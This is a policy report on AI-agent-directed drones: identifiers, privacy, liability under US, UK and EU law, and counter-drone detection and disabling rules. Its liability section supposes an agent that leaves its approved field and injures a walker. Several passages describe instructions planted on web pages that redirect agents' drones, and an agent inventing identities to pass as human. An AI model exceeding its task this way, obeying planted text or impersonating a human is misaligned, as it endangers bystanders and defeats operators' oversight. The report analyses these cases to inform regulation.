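One possible remedy is to give AI agents identifiers too. Designers would first have to decide whether an identifier refers to the model, the customer's account or the running agent. A model identifier would help a regulator find every flight affected by a defect in that model, but many customers may use the same model. An account identifier would lead investigators to someone who can answer questions. For a particular flight, the most useful identifier would be one issued to the running agent when it starts a job and linked to both the model and the account.

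The drone could broadcast this number with its Remote ID, or the operator could register it with a traffic service before take-off. Registering it needs no new field in the signal. *TBRD* already describes a service that distributes information about each mission along with the first key, and the same record could include an agent's identifier. An authorised investigator who received the drone's session ID could then find both the operator and the agent.

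The identifier could also be recorded beside each command in the server's log. On some flights, a person might launch the drone, one agent fly the survey and a second agent order the return. A single identifier for the whole flight would not record these changes of control. Adding a 16-byte identifier to each of 50 commands would take only 800 bytes, so storage is no obstacle.

Recording which model and host program direct each drone would help most when one fault affects many operators. Suppose an instruction planted on a popular weather site sends 40 farmers' drones off course on the same morning, in 12 different states. Each police force sees one odd flight and suspects one farmer. If the flight records showed that the same model and host program were directing all 40 drones, the FAA could spot the connection that day and warn everyone else using that model and program.

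An identifier would be much less useful against someone who wants to avoid responsibility. A person could fly by hand under an agent's number and blame the software. An intruder with a stolen login would have the agent's genuine number, and a person who runs an open model on their own computer might never request one. A missing number would not prove that a human was flying. An AI agent has already invented online identities during a test, so an agent could fill in a form as if it were human. Identifiers would be most reliable if the server refused to relay commands from any agent without one, and if a company other than the operator kept a copy of the log.

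### The cost in privacy

Remote ID already reveals enough that someone with a few receivers around a town could record where each delivery drone goes and work out which households order from which shops. The drone company Wing argues in *Broadcast-Only Remote Identification of Drones May Have Unintended Consequences for American Consumers* that people would not accept such surveillance of their taxi trips and should not accept it for drone flights.

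Wing, which has a commercial interest because it runs delivery drones, would rather let operators comply over the internet, where anyone could still look up the drone overhead but the customer's details would stay protected. GAO found support for networked data among other commercial operators, who consider it necessary for managing traffic, but little willingness to develop it alongside the broadcast the law already requires. In May 2026 the FAA told GAO that the final version of Part 108 would set out a way forward.

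An agent identifier would let anyone picking up a drone's signal learn more about the agent's user. If the identifier were the same on every flight, a stranger could link a farmer's crop surveys to the parcels her agent ordered and the roof inspection it booked, even if three different companies owned the drones. Changing the identifier for each job would prevent most of this, provided that only authorised investigators could link it to her account. Their searches would also need to be logged, because officials could misuse the look-up too.

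Researchers have proposed ways to hide more of the broadcast. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) describes systems in which drones send anonymous messages, and others in which only receivers with a group's key can read the messages. The second kind would keep strangers from snooping, but it would also prevent a neighbour from identifying a drone hovering over her yard.

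Another approach is to broadcast a slightly wrong position. In a common version of this method, the random error meets the following condition for any two true positions *x* and *x′* and any reported position *z*:

$$P(z \mid x) \le e^{\varepsilon\, d(x,x')}\, P(z \mid x')$$

Here *d* is the distance between the two true positions, and a smaller *ε* gives more privacy. If *ε* is 0.02 per metre and two houses are 20 metres apart, any reported position is at most 1.5 times as likely to come from one house as from the other, so a listener learns little about which house received the parcel. The average error, 2/*ε*, is 100 metres. That is far too large for drones to avoid each other, and it would leave the farmer's neighbour unable to show which side of the fence the drone was on. *UAV Traffic Management* describes a system by Brighente, Conti and Sciancalepore that masked positions and still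 detected 94 per cent of intrusions.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, wants operators to disclose more about their flights but less about individuals. In its comments on Part 108, EPIC asked the FAA to require a privacy assessment before granting a permit or certificate, and to publish what each operator's drones can do and what data they may collect. An operator could state in the same document that an AI agent chooses some of its destinations, and name the person responsible for those choices. The neighbour could then find out who to ask without anyone broadcasting the farmer's position or her agent's number.

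## Who is liable when an AI-directed drone causes harm?

The operator is usually the first to pay when an AI-directed drone injures someone, but what the victim must prove varies widely between countries. Under UK and German law, a person injured on the ground can claim without proving that anyone was careless. In the United States, they would normally have to prove negligence or a defective product. Nobody can sue or fine the AI agent itself, because the law does not treat it as a person and it owns nothing. Barez points out that product liability and consumer protection laws are untested on injuries caused by AI-powered robots, so any answer for drones has to extrapolate from existing rules.

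### A broken wrist on a footpath

Suppose a crop-advice company has built an AI agent around an LLM that it rents from an AI developer. The company hires a survey firm, which owns and operates the drone, and connects the agent to the firm's system to survey a wheat field for disease. The agent follows a line of yellow plants out of the approved area and orders the drone down to head height for a closer picture. The drone hits a woman on a public footpath and breaks her wrist. Her medical bills and lost wages come to $40,000.

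The autopilot carried out every command correctly. The survey firm had given the agent permission to move the geofence, and the firm's remote pilot was reading emails when the drone crossed the boundary.

Each of the five parties has a defence against liability for the woman's broken wrist, and all five defences can be true at once. The survey firm did not choose the route, and the pilot had only a few seconds to react. The crop-advice company asked for a survey of one field and expected the survey firm to keep the drone inside it. The AI developer had never heard of the field and may not have known that its model was directing a drone. The drone's manufacturer sold an aircraft that correctly followed the commands it received.

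### Fines from the aviation regulator

The FAA can fine larger companies up to $75,000 per violation for flying drones unsafely or without permission. For individuals and small businesses, the limit is $17,062 for some violations and $1,875 for others, according to the FAA's *Inflation adjustments of civil monetary penalties*. The $1,875 limit also applies to an "airman" acting in that role, which probably includes a certified remote pilot. These amounts normally rise with inflation every January, but the White House budget office (OMB) cancelled the 2026 increase because a lapse in government funding had left it without the price data for October 2025 (*Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, 2026).

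Actual fines have been lower than the maximum. DroneXL's *FAA Names and Shames Drone Pilots* (2026) reports fines of $1,771 to $36,770 across 18 operations, and action against the licences of eight remote pilots in 2025. The FAA has since changed its policy to require legal action whenever a flight endangers the public, as this flight did.

The FAA can impose the basic penalties without showing that anyone meant to break a rule, so it would not need to explain why the agent left the field. It could fine the survey firm for the flight and suspend the pilot's certificate. It would find it harder to penalize the crop-advice company or the AI developer, because neither operated the drone. Any fine would go to the government, so the woman would receive none of it.

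### Negligence

The woman could sue for negligence in an American court to recover her $40,000. Negligence is mostly state law, and the details vary, but she would have to show that someone owed her a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused her injury.

Her best target is the survey firm, because it let the agent move the geofence. Some courts judge whether a precaution was reasonable with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of harm without it, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

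$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose that locking the geofence would have cost the firm $100 a year in staff time, and that leaving it unlocked created a 1 in 200 chance each year of a $40,000 injury. The expected loss is $200 a year, so the firm should have locked it. Evidence about the agent's record would help the injured person's case, because a firm that knew how often models failed in the DroneServer trials could hardly claim that a mistake was unforeseeable.

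The claim about the pilot depends on how closely a careful pilot would have watched the drone. If the footpath is 60 metres beyond the boundary and the drone flies at 5 metres a second, the pilot had 12 seconds to notice and stop it. A court might expect a careful pilot to watch continuously, in which case reading emails was negligent and probably caused the injury. But if the court accepted that a glance at the screen every 30 seconds was enough, a careful pilot would have had only a 40 per cent chance of looking during those 12 seconds. The woman would then lose this part of her case, because she has to show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the accident. If she won it, the firm would normally have to pay, because employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work.

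It is not clear that employers are liable for their software's mistakes as they are for their employees'. If an employee had chosen to fly at head height over a footpath, the survey firm would almost certainly be liable for that employee's carelessness. If an AI agent made the same choice, the woman would have to show that a person behind it was careless. A firm that had locked its geofence, trained its pilot and tested the agent might owe her nothing, even if the agent got past those precautions. Replacing a worker with an agent could therefore leave the public with a weaker claim, unless courts treat an agent's mistakes as the company's own.

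The crop-advice company is also a possible defendant if it had seen the agent fly outside the boundaries of other fields and didn't tell the survey firm. A claim against the AI developer is less likely to succeed. The developer would argue that it could not foresee this use, although that argument is weak if it advertised the model for controlling drones.

### Product liability in the United States

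In many states, a person injured by a defective product can seek compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless, at least when the defect arose in production. Claims about a product's design or warnings usually involve asking whether the manufacturer could reasonably have done better, which is closer to a negligence test.

This drone had no production fault, so the woman would have to argue that its design was defective. She could say that a drone that accepts commands from other software should detect people in its path and stop. The manufacturer would reply that the sensors add cost and weight, and that the customer decides where the drone flies. Her claim against the agent's maker faces a more basic obstacle, because American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. An AI developer that supplies its model over the internet will say that it sells a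 service rather than a product.

### Crimes that require knowledge or intent

Criminal law applies easily to a person who tells an AI agent to fly a drone at someone, because the agent is the weapon. The footpath case is harder because most serious offences require a person who intended the harm, knew of it or consciously took the risk, and no person decided to fly the drone near the woman.

One FAA penalty shows the difficulty, although it is civil rather than criminal. A drone operator who "knowingly or recklessly" interferes with firefighting, police work or an emergency response can face a penalty of up to $26,116. Suppose the woman is a paramedic treating a patient on the footpath, and the agent read an alert about the emergency ten minutes earlier. The pilot knew the drone was flying but had not seen the alert, which was in a conversation log that no person had read. The system contained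 all the information needed to avoid the interference, but no one person had it, so it is hard to say that anyone acted knowingly.

Recklessness is easier to prove if there was an earlier warning. If the same agent had left its approved area twice in the previous month and the survey firm kept using it unchanged, the firm's managers knew about the risk and took it anyway. This can favor a firm that never reads its logs, because it learns of fewer warnings. Prosecutors can address this only where the law also punishes a failure to check.

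In the UK, it is already a crime to endanger an aircraft by communicating false information. *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), a review by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, suggests extending this offence to anyone who deliberately deploys an automated system for that purpose, even if the system composes the false message. Intent would then be judged at the point of deployment, which would close a gap for people who use an agent to do harm indirectly. The change would not cover the survey firm, because it deployed its agent to inspect wheat.

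Article 265 of the UK's Air Navigation Order fits the firm better because it makes breaching many aviation safety requirements a crime in itself. The Law Commission found the article unnecessarily complicated and unclear about the available defences, and noted that prosecutions are rare.

### The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lists software as a product, while American law leaves open whether it is one. Under the directive, anyone who develops a product counts as its manufacturer, so the makers of an AI agent and of the LLM inside it can both be liable for a defect even if they were not careless.

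The directive covers products first placed on the EU market, or first put into commercial use there, from 9 December 2026. The original text covered products supplied "after 9 December" and the 1985 directive covered those supplied before that date, so neither covered products released on the day itself. A correction in May 2026 closed this gap. Older products stay under the old rules unless a substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones (Product Law Perspective, 2026). If a drone sold in 2025 and an agent released in 2027 are involved in the same accident, they could therefore come under different directives.

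The woman on the footpath has her most promising claim against the crop-advice company, which developed the agent and used it commercially. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use. Flying the drone does not by itself make the survey firm a manufacturer. The AI developer made the LLM, a component of the agent, and is liable if a defect in the LLM made the agent defective. It can avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the agent's design or in the instructions that the crop-advice company gave it, so the two companies would probably argue about whose text led the model to follow the disease.

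The drone's manufacturer is liable for a defect in the drone itself. It is also liable for a defective agent connected to the drone, but only if the manufacturer made, authorised or consented to the connection. A manufacturer that sells an official AI add-on therefore has much more liability than one whose customers attach their own software.

The woman would still have to prove that the agent was defective, meaning it did not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider the product's foreseeable uses, the possible effects of other products connected to it, and whether it can keep learning after release. An AI developer might point to a warning that its model makes mistakes. That would carry some weight, because courts also consider a product's instructions, but someone walking past a field is unlikely to have read the warning.

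Several rules make her case easier to prove. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order a company to disclose the evidence it holds, including the agent's logs. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, she only has to show that one is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

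Manufacturers are normally not liable for a defect that arose after they released the product. They cannot use this defence if the defect came from software within their control, such as an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. An AI developer that updates its model therefore remains responsible for the new version. It can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict that defence.

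The directive compensates only individuals, for injuries (including recognised psychological harm) and damage to personal property, so it would cover the woman's broken phone but not a farm company's flattened wheat. It also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who contributed code to the autopilot would therefore not be liable under it, though a company that built the same code into a drone it sold could be.

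### The proposal that the EU withdrew

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with claims based on fault, such as a claim that the survey firm had supervised the agent badly. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 but later withdrew it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have reduced the evidence claimants needed, let courts request evidence from AI providers, and presumed causation in certain conditions. That presumption could have helped the woman with the 12-second problem by making the firm show that better monitoring would not have saved her.

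The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it expected to withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). It gave formal notice on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). National law therefore still decides how an injured person would prove that an EU operator was at fault.

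### Strict liability on the ground, and insurance

The woman's claim would be much simpler in the UK. Under section 76 of the Civil Aviation Act 1982, the owner of an aircraft is strictly liable for damage it causes to people or property on the ground. If someone leases the aircraft long term, they are liable instead of the owner. She would need to prove only that the drone hit her in flight and what her injury cost. Her claim could fail if her own negligence contributed to the accident. The survey firm would pay the $40,000 and could then try to recover it from anyone legally at fault, such as the crop-advice company.

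The Law Commission concluded that this system would continue to work for both remotely piloted and autonomous drones. It was less satisfied with the law on claims against manufacturers and software designers and began a separate review of product liability in 2025.

Section 76 is much less helpful to someone who suffers an intrusion without damage. If the drone had only hovered over the woman's garden, the section would usually prevent her from suing for trespass or nuisance, as long as the height was reasonable and the flight complied with air navigation orders. The Law Commission notes that many rules limiting intrusive drone flights are not in those orders, and recommends that protection from these claims should depend on following those rules too.

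German law also makes an aircraft's keeper strictly liable. Every drone in Germany must have liability insurance, according to a leaflet from the insurer VHV. VHV's own household policy covers remote-controlled models of up to 5 kilograms for private use, so a survey firm would need a different policy. An insurer whose policy covers "remote-controlled" aircraft might argue that it never agreed to cover a drone whose route an AI agent had chosen.

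In the United States, Part 107 does not require liability insurance, so a small survey firm might lose in court and be unable to pay the damages.

### If an attacker redirected the agent

Suppose the agent flew the drone out of the field because an outsider had planted an instruction in a web page it read. The woman's strongest legal claim is against the attacker, who caused the flight deliberately. That claim is worth little if nobody can find the attacker, or if the attacker is abroad or has no money.

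Her British claim against the drone's owner is the same, because strict liability does not depend on why the drone hit her. The survey firm would bear the loss unless it could recover the money from the attacker or someone else at fault.

An American negligence claim becomes harder to win, because the firm would argue that a stranger's crime caused the injury. The plaintiff could answer that this kind of attack was well known, and that a geofence the agent could not change would have stopped the drone whoever was directing it. She would probably lose if the firm had taken sensible precautions and the attacker had got around them.

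Under the EU's product rules, a manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same when a product defect and a third party's act both contributed to the damage. The woman's claim would therefore depend on whether the agent should have resisted the planted instruction, and a court would take account of any applicable cybersecurity requirements. If the agent was defective, the crop-advice company would owe her the full $40,000. If no agent on the market could have resisted the attack, she might struggle to show a defect.

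An attacker who takes control of a drone remotely would commit several crimes, but not hijacking under UK law, because that offence applies only to a person on board the aircraft who uses force or threats. The Law Commission recommends extending it to people who take control from elsewhere by technological means, in line with an international protocol that the UK has signed but not ratified.

### If nobody can identify the operator

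In the third version, the drone breaks up in a river, nobody has recorded its Remote ID signal, and no company comes forward. In theory she still has every claim against the operator, but she can't find out who the operator is. Compulsory insurance doesn't help either, because she can't find out which insurer to claim from.

Under the British rule, the owner's liability does not depend on who was at the controls, which is an advantage if investigators can trace the owner from a serial number.

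The woman could also bring a product claim if the wreckage shows who made the drone. The EU directive lets her ask a distributor to name the manufacturer, importer or its own supplier, and makes the distributor liable if it fails to do so within a month. But she would have to show that the drone was defective, and it flew normally. Any defect was in an agent she cannot identify. She has three years to sue once she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible, and the claim normally expires ten years after the product's release.

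The directive allows but does not require member states to use or set up schemes to compensate victims who cannot obtain compensation from anyone liable. These schemes cover only damage caused by defective products.

| Claim | The agent exceeded its task | An attacker redirected it | Nobody can identify the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| US negligence claim against the operator | Succeeds if someone's carelessness caused the injury | Succeeds if the operator should have guarded against the attack | Has no defendant |
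| UK claim against the drone's owner | Succeeds without proof of fault | Succeeds without proof of fault | Succeeds if investigators can find the owner |
| EU product claim against the agent's maker | Succeeds if the agent was defective | Succeeds in full if the agent was defective | Fails unless investigators can identify the agent |
| Who probably bears the loss | The operator, the agent's maker or an insurer | The operator in the UK; possibly the victim in the US | The victim, her health insurer or the public |

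### Should operators always pay?

The first option for reform is to make drone operators strictly liable everywhere, much as owners are in the UK. The operator decides to fly, chooses the equipment and holds most of the records, while a passer-by cannot inspect an LLM. Strict liability would also remove the advantage a company might gain by replacing an employee with an AI agent.

Operators can object that strict liability would make them pay for faults in a model that they can neither see nor repair. The usual reply is that an operator, such as a survey firm, can in principle recover its money from the company at fault. But a small firm has little hope of negotiating with a large AI company whose standard contract disclaims responsibility. The EU directive bans such disclaimers against the injured person, but it does not stop one business from using them against another. Strict liability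 for operators would be fairer if the law also limited the disclaimers that AI developers could impose on them.

### Should AI developers pay more?

The argument for placing more liability on developers is that only they can correct a fault in the model, and one correction protects everyone who uses it. Barez thinks market pressure will keep pushing companies to release products quickly rather than carefully until regulators assign liability explicitly.

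However, a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and its developer cannot test it everywhere a drone might fly. A developer facing unlimited liability might forbid its customers to connect the model to drones. Careful operators would then lose a useful tool, while careless ones would ignore the ban. Lawmakers could address this problem by tying liability to the uses that a developer advertises or knowingly supports. A company that sold a drone-control package would then be responsible for its performance, but a developer would have a lighter duty if someone connected its model to a drone against its terms.

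In the EU, opponents of the AI Liability Directive had a different objection, that the product rules were already sufficient. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that the Parliament's internal market committee considered the proposal "premature and unnecessary". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, argued that it would have led to different rules in different member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament, accepted that the two laws overlapped but saw enough "loopholes" to continue work on the directive, as Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports. The footpath case supports Voss, because the woman could recover nothing under the product rules if the agent met every reasonable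 standard and the survey firm supervised it badly.

### Who should make sure the money is there?

The argument for compulsory insurance is that a bankrupt firm may be unable to pay the compensation it owes. Insurance need not be expensive. If a firm makes 2,000 flights a year and one flight in 100,000 causes a $40,000 injury, the average cost is $800 a year, or 40 cents a flight. That accident rate is hypothetical, and a real premium would also have to cover rarer, much worse accidents.

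Insurers do not yet know how often AI-directed drones cause accidents, and a flaw in a widely used model could lead to hundreds of claims in one day. Insurance also gives a firm less reason to be careful, because the insurer pays for the harm. Insurers can deal with some of these problems by charging more for a poor safety record, requiring a locked geofence, and buying their own insurance against a year of unusually high claims. They need accident data to set prices. The Law Commission recommends that the UK government consider access to such data in its review of drone insurance, along with war risk and the extra danger when one pilot flies several aircraft. Some respondents to its consultation wanted the insurance requirement to depend on a flight's overall risk instead of the drone's weight or whether the flight is commercial. That would suit drones directed by AI agents, because a light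 drone under an unreliable agent could be riskier than a heavy one on a fixed route.

Only a compensation fund would help the woman when nobody can identify the operator. An annual fee of $2 on each of 500,000 drones could cover 25 injuries like hers a year. Careful owners might reasonably resent paying for people who escaped detection. But someone has to bear the loss, and the owners benefit from flying drones, while she was only out for a walk. Many countries already accept this reasoning for victims of hit-and-run drivers.

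### Could an agent owe duties of its own?

The most radical proposal is to make AI agents themselves answerable to the law. An agent could have a legal duty to stay inside its approved area, and perhaps an account to pay for any harm it causes. This would address the hardest case for criminal and negligence law, in which the agent made a bad choice but no person did.

Punishing an agent would achieve little, because it has no liberty to lose and its owner can delete it and start another copy. A company could also assign its riskiest flights to an agent with no money, leaving victims with only the software to sue. Supporters of holding agents liable could require every agent to carry insurance and keep its owner liable for anything beyond that. Those conditions would make the proposal safer, but it would then have almost the same effect as strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators.

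A more practical version specifies what the machine must do and makes a company responsible for it. UK law, like the EU's, requires an operator in the specific category to allocate the remote pilot's duties on an autonomous flight. The Law Commission thinks this is difficult when there is no remote pilot. It recommends requiring the operator to use a drone that can keep to its authorised limits, avoid crewed aircraft and break off a flight that endangers people. It also recommends that every autonomous drone carry a flight data recorder. If the rule on the drone's capabilities had applied to the flight over the footpath, and nobody had been able to intervene, a court could have asked whether the survey firm had chosen a drone capable of staying in the field, without needing to ask what the agent knew or intended.

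## How can an autonomous drone be detected and stopped, and who may stop it?

Most small drones exchange radio signals with an operator, so defenders usually find them by listening for those signals and stop them by blocking the signals or taking over the link. Both methods can fail against a drone that navigates by itself, because it may transmit nothing and need no instructions. In the United States, only certain federal agencies could lawfully disable a drone until December 2025, when Congress extended the power to state and local officers who complete federal training. Phone, cloud and software companies can sometimes stop an AI-directed drone too, but seldom before it reaches its destination.

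### Radar, radio, cameras and microphones

The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Counter-Drone Systems* (2019) explains that radar sends out radio pulses and picks up the echoes, and that software then tries to tell drones from birds. Small drones are difficult targets because the strength of an echo, *P*, depends on how well the object reflects, *σ*, and falls with the fourth power of its distance, *R*:

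$$P \propto \frac{\sigma}{R^4}$$

If a drone reflects one hundredth as much of a radar's signal as a light aircraft does, a radar that can detect the aircraft at 20 km will detect the drone at only about 6.3 km. The distance is shorter still if the drone is flying behind trees or buildings.

Radio detectors scan the frequencies that most drones use, and some can identify the type of drone or locate its controller. They miss a drone that isn't transmitting, and may not distinguish one that uses a mobile network from nearby phones. Cameras, including infrared ones that detect heat, can show whether a drone is carrying something, but fog and obstacles block their view. Microphones are cheap and work in the dark, but they only work at short range and away from loud noise. A microphone that detects a drone 300 metres away gives 20 seconds' warning if the drone approaches at 15 metres a second.

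The FAA's *UAS Detection Technical Considerations* treats radar and radio detection as the main ways of raising an alarm, and cameras and microphones mostly as ways of confirming it. If a drone emits no radio signals, the first alert will therefore usually have to come from radar, which is prone to mistaking birds for drones. Suppose a radar tracks 1,000 birds a day and mistakes 1 per cent of them for drones, while one real drone passes each day and the radar recognises it 95 per cent of the time. The radar will produce about ten false alarms a day, and fewer than one alert in ten will be real. Repeated false alarms may make guards slower to check new alerts.

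American law also makes radio detection the hardest method to use. Intercepting a drone's communications may break wiretapping laws, so CISA, the federal agency that advises owners of critical infrastructure, tells them to consult a lawyer before using detection equipment. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2026), police don't need the special powers described below to use radar, cameras or microphones, though a radar may need a radio licence. Anyone can receive Remote ID, which a self-navigating drone must normally broadcast like any other. The difficult case is therefore an autonomous drone that breaks this rule or whose transmitter has failed.

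### Jammers, nets and lasers

Jammers and takeover systems stop a drone without hitting it. A jammer transmits on the frequencies the drone uses, so the drone can no longer receive commands, send video or work out its position from satellites. A takeover system replaces the operator's commands with its own and can land the drone somewhere safe.

Other methods stop a drone physically. FedScoop's *FBI, DHS emphasize no-drone zones as World Cup kicks off* (2026) describes the DroneHunter, a drone made by Fortem that catches other drones by firing a net at them. Some interceptors ram their target. Directed-energy weapons burn part of the drone with a laser or disrupt its electronics with microwaves.

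| Method | Drone that an AI model commands from the cloud | Drone that navigates by itself | Main danger to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming the command link | Cuts off the model and usually triggers a failsafe | Has little or no effect | Disrupts phones and other radios nearby |
| Jamming satellite positioning | May make the drone drift, hover or land | Works only if the drone relies on satellites | Disrupts navigation on other aircraft |
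| Taking over the link | Can bring the drone down under control | Fails if the drone accepts no outside commands | The drone may crash if the takeover only partly works |
| Net or ramming | Works if the interceptor can catch it | Works equally well | A falling drone, or a collision with another aircraft |
| Laser or microwaves | Works within range | Works within range, unless the drone has suitable protection | A falling drone, dazzled pilots or damaged electronics |

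A moving drone that loses power keeps travelling forward as it falls. At 15 metres a second and a height of 100 metres, it takes about 4.5 seconds to fall and lands about 68 metres further on, ignoring air resistance. Police who disable it over an empty car park could therefore drop it onto people queuing outside a stadium. Some net systems reduce this risk by towing the captured drone away or lowering it on a parachute.

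The federal rules for state and local police require officers to use the least disruptive method that will work. They must not act if acting would create more danger than the drone does. For a camera drone over a packed grandstand, the safest choice may be to watch it until it leaves.

### Cutting off the AI

If an LLM in a data centre is directing a drone, jamming the link immediately stops the LLM from controlling it. The autopilot then follows its failsafe, which does not always end the flight. If the route is stored on the autopilot and the operator has set the drone to continue after losing its link, it will fly to every remaining waypoint. Officers on the ground may not know which setting the operator chose.

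Jamming a drone's link can also create a danger if the drone responds by returning home. A drone hovering harmlessly beside an airport may fly over a runway if the runway is on its direct route home. A takeover system avoids this by directing the drone to a chosen landing site.

Jamming is harder to justify when the drone uses a mobile network, as the Operation Spiderweb drones did, because the people nearby depend on the same network. A jammer strong enough to cut off the drone might also prevent someone from calling an ambulance.

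Jamming the command link of a drone that carries its own navigation does not disable the software choosing its path. A jammer may still disrupt the drone's navigation if it relies on satellite positioning, but not if it steers by comparing camera images with a stored map. The remaining ways to stop it are mostly physical, and they require locating the drone precisely and having the right equipment nearby.

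A drone doesn't need AI to fly without a control link, because an ordinary autopilot can follow a stored route. Onboard AI makes a drone harder to predict because it can change the route in response to what the drone's sensors detect. If police know that a drone is following a fixed route, they can clear the ground beneath it, but this is harder if the drone is searching for something.

AI also makes it harder to judge whether a drone is a threat. The federal rules call for warning the remote pilot before any action, if time and equipment allow, and list a failure to respond as one sign of danger. But if an AI agent launched the drone from a dock at night, there may be nobody to receive the warning. The farmer's drone, following crop disease towards a crowded agricultural show, would look just like one whose operator was ignoring the police.

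The officers have to judge whether the aircraft poses a risk now, based on its position, speed and load, but they don't have to work out whose goals the flight serves.

### Who may disable a drone in the United States?

A person who finds a drone over their yard may not shoot it down or jam it. Doing so could violate federal laws against destroying aircraft, hacking computers or interfering with radio communications, depending on the method. The same laws long prevented local police from stopping drones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026).

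The federal departments of Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security already had the authority to respond to drones, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026). The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, extended similar powers to state, local, tribal and territorial police and to prison authorities. These new powers expire on 31 December 2031. Those of the Justice and Homeland Security departments expire three months earlier, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and the Evolving Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS) Landscape*.

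The two departments issued detailed rules on 1 July 2026. Officers can qualify to use restricted detection equipment by completing an online course. To disable drones, they must also hold a Part 107 remote pilot certificate and complete a two-week residential course run by the FBI, or a shorter one if they work only at prisons. When the rules were issued, the FBI's centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, so most of the country's police forces had nobody qualified to disable a drone.

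Even trained officers need a plan signed by a senior official for each counter-drone operation. Their agency must notify the federal government 30 days ahead, or as early as it can if that isn't feasible. A plan usually lasts up to 30 days, but one for a prison or power station can last a year. The agency must tell the FAA within five minutes of switching on a system that can disable drones, and report any use of it within 48 hours.

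The officer at the controls makes the final decision. A police chief can order that officer to hold off but can't order an attack on a drone that the officer considers harmless. Contractors may maintain the equipment but may not operate it against a drone or decide that one is a threat. These restrictions reduce the risk of a hasty mistake, but they also require an agency to have enough trained officers to cover every shift.

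These rules suit a stadium or prison much better than a village. Suppose the neighbour calls the police because the farmer's drone is hovering over the yard. The local force probably has no plan for that street, and a camera over a yard might not be a credible threat. The quickest lawful response would usually be to find the farmer and ask her to land the drone. If the same drone flew into a stadium where trained officers had a signed plan, they could consider stopping it in the air.

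### The dispute over jamming

Police who want to use a jammer also need permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio. The FCC's *Counter-UAS Spectrum Authority for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement* (2026) gave them permission for 180 days from 2 July, but only for models on a federal list of authorised systems. The police rules sometimes allow unlisted models if the list has no entries yet for that type of equipment, so an agency could comply with those rules and still lack FCC permission to use its jammer.

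Section 333 of the Communications Act forbids deliberate interference with licensed radio communications. The FCC's wireless bureau decided that police acting under the SAFER SKIES Act can share the federal government's immunity from that ban. In August, CTIA, the trade association of the US mobile industry, asked the FCC to reconsider this and three related decisions. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026), CTIA argues that Congress exempted police from several other laws but not from Section 333, and that local police are not acting as agents of the federal government.

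CTIA also wants a closely monitored trial before police use jammers more widely, and clear protection for other users of the airwaves. The federal rules already require an interference assessment before a radio-emitting system can go on the authorised list. This assessment should identify equipment that is harmful wherever it is used, but a jammer's effect also depends on where police use it and how many people are nearby. CTIA's case for a trial is strongest for drones on mobile networks, because police would be jamming a signal that its members' customers also use.

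### What happened at the 2026 World Cup

The football World Cup in June and July 2026 was the first large test of the new arrangements. A White House official said all 78 matches in the United States had counter-drone equipment, according to ABC News' *All 78 World Cup matches have counter-drone technology* (2026). The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Successful Counter-Drone Efforts Helped Keep Millions of Fans Safe* (2026) reports that the FAA imposed nearly 250 temporary flight restrictions over stadiums, fan festivals, hotels and training grounds.

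About halfway through the 2026 World Cup, officials had counted 1,139 drone detections, over 300 "mitigations" and over 500 seizures, according to Gulf News' *More than 1,000 drones detected since start of World Cup* (2026). The official who gave the first two figures said the mitigations had not involved force but did not explain how they worked. The FBI had detected nearly 1,600 illegal drones by 15 July and later announced that it had seized more than 700, according to Police1's *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup* (2026).

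The halfway figures include about 200 more seizures than mitigations. If officials counted both consistently, officers must have seized many of the drones without disabling them in flight, probably by finding the pilots, which was the job of ground teams at the venues. Finding the pilots worked because they were close enough to find, which may not be true when an AI agent directs the drone from a server. Officers might then find only an empty dock, or a van whose driver knows nothing about the flight.

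None of these accounts gives the number of false alarms or of drones that the sensors missed. Seizures equalled roughly 44 per cent of detections, which may be partly because one drone can cause several detections and some drones will have left before anyone reached them. A drone that transmitted nothing and that no sensor detected would not appear in the figures. The results show that police can deal with a large number of drones at planned events, but they provide little evidence of how well the equipment would find an autonomous drone that transmitted nothing.

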